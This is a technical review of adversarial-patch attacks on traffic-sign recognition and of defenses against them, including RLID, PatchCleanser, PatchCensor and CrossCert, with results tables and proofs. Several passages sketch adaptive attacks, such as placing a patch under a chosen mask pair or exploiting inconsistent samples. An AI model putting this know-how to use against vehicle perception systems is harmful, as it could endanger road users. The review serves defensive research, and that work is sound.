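| Attack | No defense | Digital watermarking | Local gradient smoothing | RLID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown patch with BPDA | 4.38% | 5.00% | 77.37% | 89.38% |
| LaVAN with BPDA | 8.75% | 15.00% | 68.50% | 88.00% |

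They conclude that RLID's robustness to adaptive attacks is excellent. The watermarking column confirms on road signs what Chiang and colleagues found on photographs, but the smoothing column gives reason to doubt the conclusion. Smoothing keeps 77% and 69% here, but it kept only 3% to 14% when Chiang and colleagues computed gradients through it directly. The two studies used different images, classifiers and patch sizes, but a gap this large suggests that the BPDA attack was weak. If the attack fails against a defense with a known weakness, its failure against RLID is poor evidence that RLID is robust.

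The stand-in used for RLID in the backward pass may explain this, but Chen and Wei do not specify it. If it was the identity function, the gradients measure how the patch's colours would affect the classifier if they reached it. RLID replaces those colours with colours based on the surroundings, so the gradients have little to do with the final label. They also don't show how to make the localizer miss the patch, which is what an attacker most needs to know.

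RLID consists of neural networks, so an attacker who knows their weights can compute gradients through the localizer, inpainter and classifier as if they were one network. Tramèr et al. recommend testing any defense this way, but Chen and Wei report no such test. Until someone runs one, the figure of about 88% applies only to attackers who know of the defense but have poor information about how it responds to their patch.

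### Sign detection in street scenes

RLID performed much worse with a detector. Chen and Wei tested it with YOLOv4 on TT100K, a dataset of Chinese street scenes, using 546 training images, 50 test images and 10 types of sign. Patches covered 3% of the image. The scores are mean average precision, where 1 is perfect.

| Attack | No defense | Local gradient smoothing | RLID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.51 |
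| Brown patch | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| LaVAN | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.45 |

Without an attack, the undefended detector scored 0.89, so RLID recovers about 30% to 46% of the score lost to the attacks. Smoothing lowered the score further for two of the three attacks. Chen and Wei blame the larger images, in which signs are small and the background interferes with repainting. They don't give RLID's score on unattacked scenes, so any effect it has on a detector there is unknown. All these figures are rough because the test used only 50 images.

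### Posters that pass for stop signs

The patches described so far are added to a genuine sign. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests defenses against DiffSign, an attack that uses a text-to-image model to restyle a sign's whole appearance. The resulting picture keeps enough of the sign's look for a detector to classify it as a stop sign or a speed limit, but to a person it resembles graffiti or a logo. The attacker can put the picture on a billboard or the back of a van without touching a real sign.

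In outdoor tests with posters 60 centimetres square, the detector reported the intended sign in 83.3% of video frames. Two production cars did so in 97% of test drives. Of 121 people shown the attack images, 21% thought they contained a real sign, compared with 90% for ordinary signs.

Ma and colleagues tried three defenses that locate patches:

- SAC, short for Segment and Complete, uses a trained network to mark every pixel that seems to belong to a patch. It then masks out the marked region before the sign detector runs.
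- NAPGuard adds a second object detector, trained to find adversarial patches instead of signs. The defense removes what this detector finds.
- NutNet uses a generative model of what clean images look like. It treats regions that don't fit the model as adversarial.

The attack succeeds here when the detector reports the fake sign. The last column gives the share of genuine signs the detector still finds with the defense running.

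| Defense | Attack success rate | Genuine signs detected |
|---|---|---|
| NAPGuard | 83% | 97% |
| SAC | 58% | Not reported |
| NutNet | 44% | 4% |

NAPGuard barely alters real signs, but it also appears not to weaken the attack. Ma and colleagues do not give the undefended rate for this exact test, though they measured 83% outdoors, and the stop-sign version reached 82.2% in simulation.

NutNet has the lowest attack success rate, but it is useless on a road because a detector running behind it finds only 4% of real signs, compared with 44% of fake ones. SAC has an attack success rate of 58%, but its detection rate on real signs is missing. Without that figure, we can't tell whether SAC recognises the attack or erases signs of every kind, as NutNet does.

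Ma and colleagues attribute the results to the resemblance between their images and genuine signs, which leads a defense to either mask both or keep both. In another experiment that helps explain this, they had the model produce fake stop signs with one feature left out and measured how often the detector and 100 people recognised a stop sign.

| Feature left out | Detector | People |
|---|---|---|
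| Text | 82% | 19% |
| Pattern | 71% | 37% |
| Colour | 69% | 28% |
| Shape | 62% | 35% |
| All four | 54% | 16% |

People recognize a stop sign mostly by the word "STOP", while the detector relies more on shape and colour. A red octagon with a ghost painted on it therefore fools the detector through features it shares with real stop signs. A localizer has no foreign region to find, and a defense that removed the parts that trigger the detector would remove real signs too.

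The test is somewhat unfair to these defenses, which were designed for patches on otherwise normal scenes. A fake sign has no true label to restore, and the right response is to ignore the whole poster. But the attack was not optimised against any of the three defenses, and an attacker who included the localizer in the optimisation might do even better.

### Checking the picture against the label

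Ma and colleagues also tested ContraNet, which compares what the image depicts with the features that led the network to its label. It treats a mismatch as an attack and does not search for a region. A picture of a ghost that the network labels "stop" should fail this check.

ContraNet caught the fake signs without text and missed those with text. Ma and colleagues don't report how many images of each kind they tried, so this is a qualitative result. The text didn't have to be readable to people. Apparently, ContraNet accepted an image as a stop sign if it had something that looked like lettering in the right place.

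They still consider the approach promising and suggest making recognition models give more weight to text. An attacker would then have to paint something closer to a legible "STOP", and passers-by would be more likely to notice a fake sign. This could help against posters, but it seems less useful against stickers on real signs, where genuine text is already present, and for the many signs that have only a pictogram.

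### Patches along a sign's edge

In December 2025, Ji and colleagues presented a ring-shaped patch that stays on a real sign without looking out of place. The ring leaves the pictogram uncovered. Its width is 4% of the image's shorter side, and it covers less than 10% of the pixels on average.

A network generates the ring's colours. Its training loss rewards wrong labels but penalises any difference in colour, texture and frequency content between the ring and the sign around it. It also penalises total variation, which BlurNet used in a defense to measure sharp jumps. Local gradient smoothing and RLID's outline decoder depend on these cues.

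Ji and colleagues tested the attack on 265 images of Chinese signs. Its highest success rates over 100 rounds of training were 92% on MobileNet, 89% on ResNet-18, 84% on GTSRB-CNN and 80% on ResNet-50. They also tested signs printed on A4 paper and photographed from up to 1.5 metres away. GTSRB-CNN, the network used to design these signs, misclassified them 78.3% of the time, and the other three networks did so between 43% and 52% of the time.

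Ji and colleagues did not test any defense, so it is unknown whether a localizer would find the ring. It might, because the colour penalty starts only when the difference exceeds 12 on a standard perceptual scale, and they describe differences of 10 to 49 as clearly noticeable. They had also not yet run a study with human observers. Defenders could also train a localizer on rings, although the attacker could then switch to another shape.

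If a localizer did find the ring, removing it would be easy, because the pictogram stays intact and an inpainter can copy plain border colour from both sides. Running RLID on these signs, once as published and once with rings added to its training, would show how much its performance depends on familiar shapes.

### When the suspicious region is a digit

All the localizers assume that an attack differs from the rest of the sign in some measurable way. Local gradient smoothing relies on sharp changes in pixel values, digital watermarking on a strong influence on the predicted label, RLID on a visible outline, and NutNet on a departure from normal images. A square patch of noise has all these properties, but so do parts of a genuine sign. The digits on a speed limit sign, for example, are black on white with hard edges, and they influence the label more than anything else on the sign.

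*Jujutsu* (2021) objects that defenses with fixed thresholds wrongly flag many ordinary images, because natural features exceed the thresholds too. The results on the German signs support this for digital watermarking, which made VGG19 misread 121 more signs out of 800 even with no attack, presumably because it erased features the network was using. It had also lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet by 12%. With smoothing, VGG19 misread only eight more signs, so the smoothing threshold evidently leaves most digits and pictograms intact.

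Whether a clean cost is acceptable depends on how common attacks are. Let c be the accuracy that a defense loses on clean signs, g the accuracy it gains on attacked ones, and q the share of signs that carry a patch. The defense reduces the total number of errors only if

$$q > \frac{c}{c + g}$$

For RLID on ResNet-50 with the Brown patch, c is 1.87 points and g is 47.76, so the threshold is 3.8%, or one sign in 27. On VGG19, the threshold is 0.9% for RLID but more than 50% for digital watermarking. Adversarial patches on real roads are surely much rarer than any of these thresholds. However, the calculation counts all errors equally, and a developer might accept several harmless mistakes to prevent one missed stop sign. It is encouraging that c is zero for RLID on Inception-V3, though 800 images are too few to detect a few extra errors per thousand signs.

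Repainting, unlike blanking, risks replacing a speed limit with a convincing wrong one. Six of the eight speed limits in GTSRB have two digits ending in zero. If the localizer marks the first digit, either because a sticker covers it or by mistake, the surroundings offer no clue whether it was a 3 or an 8. The inpainter still has to fill the gap, and its training rewards realistic results, so it may paint a crisp but incorrect digit. Chen and Wei found that the repaired images were very similar to the originals on average, but a single wrong stroke may barely change an average over whole images. They don't report results for each class, so it is unclear whether repainting affects speed limits more than other signs.

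An attacker could exploit this without fooling the classifier, by using a pattern that makes the localizer mark the real digit as a patch. The defense would then remove the digit from the image. None of these studies tested such an attack. It would be a sensible addition to any test of a localizer, as would patches with soft edges and results on clean signs reported separately for each class.

Some defenses don't search for a suspicious region. *PatchCleanser* covers every possible patch position in turn, which allows a proof of robustness. Rule-based checks compare the sign's shape with the predicted label.

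## Certified correct labels by masking: PatchCleanser on German signs

PatchCleanser masks each possible patch position in turn and compares the labels that an ordinary classifier gives the masked copies. For some images, a short proof shows that the final label is correct whatever the patch looks like. This guarantee is called certified recovery.

### Earlier certificates

Certificates before PatchCleanser restricted the kind of network a defender could use. Chiang and colleagues' 2020 method lets every pixel in the patch take any value from 0 to 1 and calculates, layer by layer, the range of each response in the network. If the true class's lowest possible score exceeds every other class's highest, no patch can change the label. These ranges widen with each layer, so the method works only for small networks with special training that takes a lot of compute. De-randomized smoothing classifies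 narrow strips of the image separately and counts their votes. With strips 4 pixels wide, one starting at each column, a 5×5 patch touches at most 8 strips. Changing 8 votes can shrink a lead by 16, so any larger lead is safe. PatchGuard uses a network in which each feature depends on only a small area of the image, and it discards the most suspicious group of features.

A narrow strip of a road sign rarely shows which sign it is. *PatchCensor* (2021), a paper on certified alarms, reports results for both voting methods on GTSRB, with a patch covering 2% of the image. De-randomized smoothing classified 52.73% of clean signs correctly and certified 15.97%. PatchGuard reached 68.64% and 33.61%. The models were fine-tuned on signs for only 30 epochs, which may have been too few, but another experiment in the paper suggests that the small regions are also a problem. When the researchers shrank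 CIFAR-10 photographs from 32 to 20 pixels across and padded the edges, de-randomized smoothing's certified accuracy fell from 51.85% to 1.03%, even after retraining.

### Covering 784 positions with 36 masks

Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal designed *PatchCleanser* to change only the input, so it works with any classifier. The defender first chooses the largest patch size to defend against. A 5×5 patch on a 32×32 image covers 2.4% of the area and can sit in 28 × 28 = 784 positions. For each position, the defense needs at least one mask that hides the whole patch.

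Masks the same size as the patch would do, but there would have to be 784 of them. Larger masks can be further apart. If the patch is p pixels wide and neighbouring masks start s pixels apart, the masks need a width of

$$w = p + s - 1$$

With s = 5, each mask is 9 pixels wide. The masks start at pixels 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 23 along each side of the image, with the last one moved back to fit. The mask at 0 covers pixels 0 to 8 and hides any patch that starts at pixels 0 to 4. The mask at 5 hides patches that start at 5 to 9, and so on, so at least one mask hides the patch wherever it starts. Six positions in each direction make 36 masks.

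### Two rounds of masking

In the first round, the defense makes 36 copies of the image, blacks out one mask's area in each, and runs the classifier on all of them. On a clean sign the labels usually agree, and the defense then returns the shared label.

The classifier's predictions on the 36 masked copies of a patched sign should disagree, because at least one mask hides the patch. A majority vote would not help. Most patch positions lie completely inside only one mask, so the attacker's label can win by 35 to 1.

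The second round therefore tests the minority labels. For every mask whose label differs from the majority, the defense keeps that mask in place and adds each of the 36 masks in turn. If the label never changes, the defense returns it. Otherwise, the defense discards it and tries the next one. If it discards them all, it returns the majority label.

Suppose a sticker makes the network classify a 30 sign as "80". When a mask hides the whole sticker, the label is "30". Adding a second mask only hides part of a clean sign, so the label stays "30" if the classifier is still accurate with two masks. Another mask might cover only half of the sticker and produce the label "50". When the second round adds the mask that hides the whole sticker, the label changes to "30", so the defense rejects "50".

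### Why the correct label survives

Let $M_a$ be a defense mask that hides the whole patch, with ones where it blacks out pixels. It is 1 wherever the patch mask m is 1, so the attacker's colours d drop out of the patched image $\tilde{x}$:

$$(1 - M_a) * \tilde{x} = (1 - M_a) * x$$

With this mask in place, the classifier receives exactly what it would have received from the clean sign. The certificate requires the classifier to be correct on the clean image under every pair of masks:

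$$f\big((1 - M_i) * (1 - M_j) * x\big) = y \quad \text{for all } i, j$$

With 36 masks there are 630 pairs of different masks, plus 36 cases in which both masks are the same and only one area is black. That makes 666 predictions. If all of them are correct, the defense cannot return a wrong label for any patched version of the image:

- If the first round is unanimous, the copy with $M_a$ is among those that agree. Its label is correct, so the unanimous label is correct.
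- If a minority label is wrong, the second round pairs its mask with $M_a$. No patch pixels remain, so the classifier gives the correct label. The label has changed, and the defense discards the wrong one.
- If the majority label is wrong, the copy with $M_a$ is in the minority with the correct label. That label stays the same under every second mask, so the defense returns it and never falls back on the majority.

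The argument holds whatever colours the attacker chooses, even if the attacker knows the weights, the masks and the algorithm. It also holds for any network architecture or training method. If any of the 666 predictions is wrong, the image isn't certified, though it's possible that no patch would succeed.

Computing the certificate requires a clean image and its true label, and a car on the road has neither. Xiang and colleagues present certified accuracy as an estimate for signs like those in the test set, not as a guarantee of a particular sign's label. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual check could not provide such a guarantee. If a patch has changed the label of a certifiable image, the mask that hides the patch restores the clean label, so the masked and unmasked labels disagree and the check fails. The paper's own method uses up to four masks at once and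 can certify some images that already carry a patch, 35.1% of them on ImageNet with a patch 16 pixels wide. Signs would probably be much harder, because four 9×9 masks could hide almost a third of a 32×32 sign.

### The fragile centre of a sign

PatchCleanser greatly improved certified accuracy on ordinary photographs. Xiang and colleagues reported 83.9% clean accuracy and 62.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet, using a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a grid of tiles) and a patch covering 2% of the image. The best earlier certified accuracy was 26.0%.

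PatchCleanser's results on house numbers suggested that it could struggle with road signs. SVHN is a dataset of small street photographs, each centred on one digit. A normally trained ResNet read 96.6% of them correctly, but PatchCleanser's certified accuracy was only 0.9% against a patch covering 2.4% of the image, since its masks can hide the strokes that tell digits apart. Training the network on images with two large squares blacked out at random, a technique called Cutout, raised certified accuracy to 65.3%.

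Saxena and colleagues found the same weakness on GTSRB. They used the 36 masks worked out above with a five-layer network that takes 32×32 inputs. They also fine-tuned a ResNet-50 (a 50-layer network pretrained on ImageNet) on signs at 128×128 pixels, where the patch is 20×20 and each mask 38×38. They tested both networks on the same 2,000 images, drawn at random from the 12,630 in the test set. After normal training, PatchCleanser certified 1.7% of the signs with the small network and 4.8% with the ResNet-50. The voting methods in *PatchCensor* had certified more signs but misclassified far more clean ones.

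The blank squares mentioned earlier, which Saxena and colleagues used to measure the effect of covering alone, were these same masks. Each of the four masks over the centre made the small network misread at least half of the signs, and the worst made it misread 59%. Certified accuracy therefore cannot exceed 41%, because the network must read a certified image correctly under every mask. Pairs of masks are harder still, since two central masks side by side hide a block of 14×9 pixels, and one wrong label among the 666 is enough to prevent certification.

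None of the 651 speed-limit signs, which differ only in their digits, passed.

### Training on the defense's own masks

Saxena and colleagues left PatchCleanser as it was and retrained the classifier on masked signs. Each training image has two masks from the defense's own set, and the network learns to output the correct label anyway:

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \, \mathbb{E}_{(i,j)} \Big[ L\big(f((1 - M_i) * (1 - M_j) * x;\, w),\, y\big) \Big]$$

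They draw mask j uniformly from all 36 masks. They draw mask i from the 16 interior masks half of the time and from the full set otherwise. About 27% of the training images therefore have at least one of the four central masks, compared with 21% if both draws were uniform. The network never trains on a complete sign. Unlike training on patches, the method needs no PGD, and blacking out two squares takes almost no computation.

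The table gives their results in percent. "Patched" refers to signs with an adversarial patch.

| Network | Training | Clean, undefended | Clean, defended | Certified | Patched, undefended | Patched, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-layer | Normal | 97.9 | 93.8 | 1.7 | 76.1 | 72.8 |
| Five-layer | On masks | 97.3 | 93.2 | 53.5 | 70.0 | 80.9 |
| ResNet-50 | Normal | 99.2 | 96.1 | 4.8 | 76.6 | 74.6 |
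| ResNet-50 | On masks | 97.9 | 93.7 | 60.0 | 80.7 | 85.7 |

For the ResNet-50, certified accuracy rises from 4.8% to 60.0%. With 2,000 images, the sampling error on the 60.0% is about ±2 percentage points. Each network was trained once, so the variation between runs is unknown, but it would have to be very large to explain a 55-point gain. The certificate also covers patches in the middle of the sign, which Rao and colleagues excluded from their tests.

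Saxena and colleagues report a drop of 2.4 percentage points in the ResNet-50's clean accuracy, from 96.1% to 93.7%, but both figures include PatchCleanser. A developer deciding whether to use the defense at all would compare 93.7% with the 99.2% that the normally trained network reaches without PatchCleanser. On the 2,000 test signs, that means 126 errors instead of 16.

Most of the loss comes from the masking, since the retrained network scores 97.9% on unmasked signs. The second round can mislabel a clean sign. If a central mask hides the digits of an 80 and the network predicts "50", adding more masks may not change the prediction, because the digits are already hidden. The defense then returns "50", even if the network labelled most of the other masked copies correctly.

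The comparison with "the original PatchCleanser" is less fair than it looks, because Saxena and colleagues use a baseline classifier that never trained on masked images, while Xiang and colleagues trained theirs with Cutout in their main experiments. Saxena and colleagues mention Cutout and cite *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) as improving on it for everyday photographs, but they don't test either kind of training on signs. Judging by the results on house numbers, Cutout alone might deliver much of the gain from 4.8% to 60.0%. So the experiment shows that training on masked signs is necessary, but not that the defense's own masks work better than random squares.

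It is also unclear how well the retrained network handles speed limits, which make up about a third of the test set. The ResNet-50's 1,200 certified images could all come from the other 1,349 signs, so it might still not certify a single speed limit. That is unlikely, because Saxena and colleagues say their training removes the failure at the centre, but results can differ greatly between classes. On ImageNet, Xiang and colleagues certified 100% of the images in some classes and 4% in others. Certified accuracy for each type of sign would be the most useful addition to the German results, and it would take no new training.

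### Between 60.0% and 85.7%

The last two columns of the table show results under an actual attack. Saxena and colleagues placed a patch at one random position on each sign and optimised its colours for 100 steps to raise the loss of the undefended network. With PatchCleanser, the retrained ResNet-50 classified 85.7% of these signs correctly.

The attack is weak, since the normally trained ResNet-50 still classified 76.6% of images correctly with no defense. In a comparable test on CIFAR-10, with 100 steps, one random position and a patch of the same relative size, an undefended transformer classified only 4.2% of images correctly. The attack also doesn't take PatchCleanser into account, so the 85.7% is little evidence of how well the defense would work against an attacker who knows about it.

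The ResNet-50's accuracy against the strongest possible patch lies between 60.0%, which the proof guarantees on these test signs, and 85.7%, the accuracy measured under this attack. The difference is 514 signs that the defended model still classified correctly but that have no certificate. Xiang and colleagues found that a modest increase in attack effort can close much of such a gap. On 1,000 ImageNet images, PatchCleanser kept 77.2% accuracy against 100 attack steps at one patch position and 69.9% against 200 steps at ten positions, compared with a certified accuracy of 63.6%. Even the stronger attack was computed on the undefended network.

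An adaptive attacker could use the certificate check to choose where to put the patch. For each of the 514 signs, at least one pair of masks makes the network misread the clean image. The attacker would put the patch under one mask of that pair. When the defense tests the correct label by adding the other mask, the label changes and the defense discards the correct one. The patch's colours then only have to push most of the remaining first-round copies towards the same wrong label, and PGD can optimize their average loss. This wouldn't succeed on every sign, since a 5×5 patch may be too weak, but running the attack would show whether the defense's real accuracy is closer to 60% or 86%.

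### Stickers outside the proof

The certificate covers one square patch of up to 2.4% of the image, or about 12 centimetres across on a stop sign, so it doesn't apply to RP2's multiple stickers.

PatchCleanser can handle two patches if it replaces each mask with a pair of masks. The certificate then requires correct labels under every combination of up to four masks. With a set of 36 masks, that takes 66,711 predictions per image, compared with 666 for one patch. Xiang and colleagues tested two patches, each covering 1% of the image, on 500 images per dataset. Certified accuracy was 76.6% on CIFAR-10 and 45.8% on ImageNet, compared with 91.2% and 63.2% for a single patch covering 2%.

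Long, thin shapes also reduce accuracy. A strip of tape across a sign may have a small area and still not fit inside any of the square masks. To cover every rectangle with up to 1% of the image's area, PatchCleanser needed masks based on six different shapes. Certified accuracy on ImageNet fell from 68.2% for squares to 49.8% for these rectangles.

Defending against a larger sticker requires larger masks. Even on photographs, where the subject often fills much of the frame, certified accuracy fell from 62.1% for a 32×32 patch to 46.1% for 64×64 and 20.5% for 112×112. Sign classifiers would probably lose accuracy faster, because a slightly larger mask can hide a whole pictogram.

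All the patches in the German study were digital. The proof allows any colours inside the square, so printing doesn't weaken it, but every pixel outside the square must stay the same. Lens blur and resizing can spread a sticker's edge into neighbouring pixels, so the defender would need to allow for a patch slightly larger than the sticker. A sticker could also change the box that the detector draws around the sign. The crop would then shift, nearly every pixel in it would change, and the certificate would no longer apply.

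### Computing cost

An undefended classifier processes each sign once, while PatchCleanser needs at least 36 passes, and more if the labels disagree. Xiang and colleagues timed both on ImageNet photographs using one graphics card. An undefended ResNet-50 took 12.9 milliseconds per image and the defended one took 569.5, about 44 times as long. A camera running at 30 frames per second delivers a new frame every 33 milliseconds.

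Saxena and colleagues don't report any times for signs, but they say they tested only 2,000 of the 12,630 images because each image takes 666 passes. Their five-layer network has 0.73 million weights, and a graphics card could process 36 small crops as one batch. The delay in a car might therefore be much shorter than the ImageNet figures suggest, but it would have to be measured.

Using fewer masks would be faster, but each mask would have to be larger. For a 5×5 patch on a 32×32 sign, the formula for mask width gives these options.

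| Number of masks | Size of each mask | Share of the sign under one mask | Predictions for the certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18×18 | 31.6% | 10 |
| 16 | 11×11 | 11.8% | 136 |
| 36 | 9×9 | 7.9% | 666 |
| 784 | 5×5 | 2.4% | 307,720 |

On ImageNet, using 4 masks instead of 36 cut the transformer's time from 672.4 to 78.8 milliseconds, but also lowered its certified accuracy from 62.2% to 44.3%. Four masks would be a poor choice for signs, since each would black out nearly a third of the image and reach the centre.

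An attacker could also slow the defense down. A patch that produces a 35-to-1 split adds only one set of second masks, but a patch that produces many different labels could force the defense to compute all 666 predictions. Xiang and colleagues describe a variant, challenger masking, that avoids this. It takes two masks with different labels, applies both to the image, and drops the mask whose label differs from the new prediction. On a certifiable image, the mask that hides the patch is never dropped, because adding another mask still gives the correct label. Each comparison removes one mask, so at most 35 are needed after the first 36 predictions. Certified accuracy is the same, but the variant makes slightly more mistakes on clean images because it tests each minority label less thoroughly.

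The same group later tried to improve efficiency with *PatchCURE* (2023), which can apply the masks to feature maps inside the network instead of to the image, so the early layers don't have to run again for every mask. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) still treats PatchCleanser as the state of the art for single-label classifiers.

Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) claim in *CertMask* that their method needs only one round of masking, so computation grows in proportion to the number of masks rather than its square. They tested it on everyday photographs and report no running times. The method also uses far more masks than PatchCleanser. For a 32×32 patch on a 224×224 image, the formula for their main setting gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks, so it needs more passes than PatchCleanser's worst case of 666.

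There is also reason to doubt the guarantee. In that setting, at least six masks hide the patch wherever it is. When the labels disagree, the method returns a label that appears exactly six times, or the majority label if no label does. If six masks hide the patch and a seventh copy also gets the correct label, that label appears seven times, so the method can return the attacker's label if it has the majority. The theorems in the paper prove that the masks cover the patch often enough, but they don't address this vote. On ImageNet, Lyu and colleagues report 75.5% certified accuracy for a 2% patch, close to the 74.3% that Xiang and colleagues had measured for a defense that only raises an alarm. This suggests that *CertMask* may be checking only that labels are correct under single masks, a weaker condition that is enough to detect a patch but not to recover the label.

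## Certified alarms: PatchCensor and its successors

PatchCleanser has to recover the correct label of a patched sign, so its certificate needs 666 correct predictions. A defense that only has to detect an attack can stop after the first round of masking and raise an alarm if the masked copies get different labels. This approach, called certified detection, guarantees either the correct label or an alarm for any patch on a certified sign.

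An alarm is easier to certify than a correct label because the sign never has to stay readable under two masks at once. The PatchCleanser group could therefore certify more ImageNet images for an alarm than for the correct label.

The disadvantage is that an alarm doesn't give the car the sign's correct label. Huang, Ma and Li, who designed *PatchCensor*, suggest that the driver could take over or the car could act cautiously. A car without a driver has only the second option. A vandal can also set off the alarm with a sticker that changes the label of only one masked copy, even if the sticker can't make the car read "80".

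### Hiding tiles from a vision transformer

PatchCensor uses a vision transformer, which cuts the image into square tiles and turns each tile into a list of numbers. In a step called attention, each layer updates every tile's list with information from the other tiles. The layers also collect information from all the tiles in an extra list, which the network uses to compute the class scores.

PatchCensor hides a region by stopping the rest of the network from attending to the tiles there, which excludes them from the calculation. PatchCleanser instead blacks out the pixels, so the network still has to process a black square.

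Huang and colleagues used 16×16-pixel tiles on images of 224×224 pixels, which makes a grid of 14×14 tiles. If tiles are P pixels wide, a patch W pixels wide can touch at most

$$N = \lceil W/P \rceil + 1$$

tiles in each direction. A 32×32 patch, about 2% of the image, can touch 3×3 tiles. A mask of that size has 12 × 12 = 144 possible positions, and one of them must hide the whole patch. Larger patches need larger masks but fewer of them. For a patch covering a quarter of the image, there are 49 masks, each hiding about a third of the picture.

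PatchCensor runs the network once on the whole image and once with each mask applied. If all the labels agree, it outputs that label. Otherwise, it raises an alarm.

### Why a successful patch leaves a disagreement

Huang and colleagues illustrate the method with a 30×30 image cut into nine 10×10 tiles. A 5×5 sticker can touch up to four tiles, so each mask hides a 2×2 block of tiles. There are four masks, one for each corner of the image.

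Suppose the image shows a 30 sign and the network outputs "30" for the whole image and under all four masks. An attacker then puts a sticker in the bottom right corner, and the network outputs "80" for the whole image. It may also output "80" under the three masks that leave the sticker visible. But the fourth mask hides the sticker completely, so the network receives the same tiles as it would from the clean sign and outputs "30". Because this differs from "80", the alarm goes off.

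In general, let $f_a$ be the network's prediction under a mask that hides the patch. If there is no alarm, then

$$f(\tilde{x}) = f_a(\tilde{x}) = f_a(x) = y$$

If PatchCensor raises no alarm on a patched version of a certified sign, its label is correct. Without an alarm, that label matches the one it gives when a mask covers the patch. The mask hides every pixel that differs from the clean sign, so the clean sign gets the same label under that mask, and its certificate guarantees that this label is correct.

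The proof also suggests a response to an alarm. On a certified sign, at least one masked copy has the correct label, so a car that gets both "30" and "80" could choose the lower limit. This would prevent dangerous speeding, but an attacker might still produce a "stop" label and halt the car on a fast road.

### German signs by patch size

Huang and colleagues compared PatchCensor with Minority Reports, a 2020 method that slides a blank square across the image and checks whether the model's predictions disagree. For the comparison, they improved Minority Reports by using a ResNet-50 and fewer mask positions. They tested both methods on GTSRB, with and without fine-tuning the networks on images with randomly hidden regions. All figures are percentages of clean test signs.

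| Largest patch | PatchCensor certified, no mask training | Minority Reports certified, no mask training | PatchCensor certified, mask training | Minority Reports certified, mask training | PatchCensor alarms, mask training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 70.3 | 36.1 | 83.1 | 56.8 | 16.0 |
| 2.0% | 40.9 | 22.0 | 70.3 | 48.4 | 28.8 |
| 4.6% | 26.0 | 11.9 | 61.3 | 36.5 | 38.1 |
| 8.2% | 18.4 | 7.2 | 49.3 | 27.8 | 50.1 |
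| 12.8% | 12.5 | 5.7 | 43.9 | 21.8 | 55.6 |
| 18.4% | 9.0 | 4.7 | 35.6 | 18.4 | 63.9 |
| 25.0% | 6.7 | 4.1 | 28.3 | 15.4 | 71.1 |

PatchCensor's clean accuracy is between 96% and 98% throughout, compared with 88% to 93% for the older method. But this measure doesn't account for alarms, so a correctly labeled sign counts as correct even if an alarm would prevent the car from using the label. With mask training and a 2% patch, PatchCensor outputs the correct label without an alarm for about 703 of every 1,000 clean signs. It raises an alarm for 288 and outputs a wrong label without an alarm for the other 9.

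Mask training helps much more with signs than with ordinary photographs. For a 2% patch, it raised certified accuracy by 29 points on GTSRB and by about 2 on ImageNet. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because a sign fills most of its image, so a mask usually hides part of the sign. That explanation is consistent with the failures under central masks in the PatchCleanser tests.

For the 2% patch, the paper reports 83.71% certified accuracy in its main comparison but 70.33% in its detailed results. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, noticed the conflict and used the lower figure. They got 74.3% certified accuracy when they applied the same alarm rule to their own network, which also makes the lower figure more believable.

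That network was a masked autoencoder, a vision transformer that first learns to reconstruct hidden parts of images. With patches covering 0.5% of the image, the rule certified 82.2% of signs with the masked autoencoder, compared with 59.1% with an ordinary vision transformer and 42.8% with a ResNet-50. The ordinary transformer had the highest clean accuracy of the three, so clean accuracy is a poor guide to choosing a network.

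The 60.0% that Saxena and colleagues certified for correct labels looks good compared with these results. Their patch was slightly larger and their guarantee was stronger, though they trained the network on pairs of masks. Testing the same network with single masks would show how many more signs it could certify for an alarm.

PatchCensor also has to make all its predictions for every sign, attacked or not. On ImageNet, Zhou and colleagues measured 4 milliseconds per image for the network alone, 20 milliseconds for the alarm check with four masks, and 155 milliseconds with 36. Four masks would be fast enough for a car's camera, but they would hide too much of the sign, as with PatchCleanser.

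### CrossCert: a correct label without an alarm

Having both guarantees would be useful, but simply running PatchCensor's check alongside PatchCleanser doesn't work, because PatchCleanser's second round starts only when the masked copies disagree, and this disagreement also sets off the alarm. The car would get an alarm every time the second round recovered the correct label.

*CrossCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by running two different recovery defenses, a slightly modified PatchCleanser and a voting method like de-randomized smoothing, and comparing their labels. It outputs PatchCleanser's label and raises an alarm if the two labels differ.

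Suppose both defenses have certificates for a 30 sign. No patch of the certified size can change either label, so both output "30" and there is no alarm. Zhou and colleagues call this unwavering certification. If only the voting defense has a certificate, a patch might make PatchCleanser output "80", but the voting defense still outputs "30", and the disagreement triggers the alarm.

The full method can sometimes guarantee an alarm when neither defense has a certificate. For each defense, it lists the combinations of patch position and wrong label that an attack might achieve. If no combination is on both lists, no single patch can make both defenses output the same wrong label. PatchCleanser also raises its own alarm whenever it falls back on a majority vote. The modified version tries the second round on every mask, so this alarm never occurs on a sign with a recovery certificate.

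CrossCert gave the unwavering guarantee to up to 44.68% of ImageNet images and 78.75% of CIFAR-10 images. Its ordinary alarm guarantee covered 64.8% of ImageNet, a little less than PatchCensor's 69.4%. Its developers did not test it on road signs. The voting defense would probably limit the unwavering guarantee there, because both defenses must certify a sign and de-randomized smoothing certified few German signs in the PatchCensor experiments, though a vision transformer might do better.

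### The 50 sign that looks like 100

All the alarm certificates so far, except CrossCert's, require the network to read the clean sign correctly under every mask. In their 2025 paper, Zhou and colleagues start from a GTSRB sign that fails this test. The network correctly reads the whole image as a 50 km/h limit and still outputs "50" under many of the masks, but it outputs "100" under the others. They call such an image an inconsistent sample.

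An attacker can exploit this by putting a patch under one of the masks that already produce "100". That masked copy is still labeled "100" because the mask hides the patch. If the patch also changes the labels of the whole image and all the other masked copies to "100", the labels are unanimous and there is no alarm. Zhou and colleagues show a patched version of the sign for which this worked.

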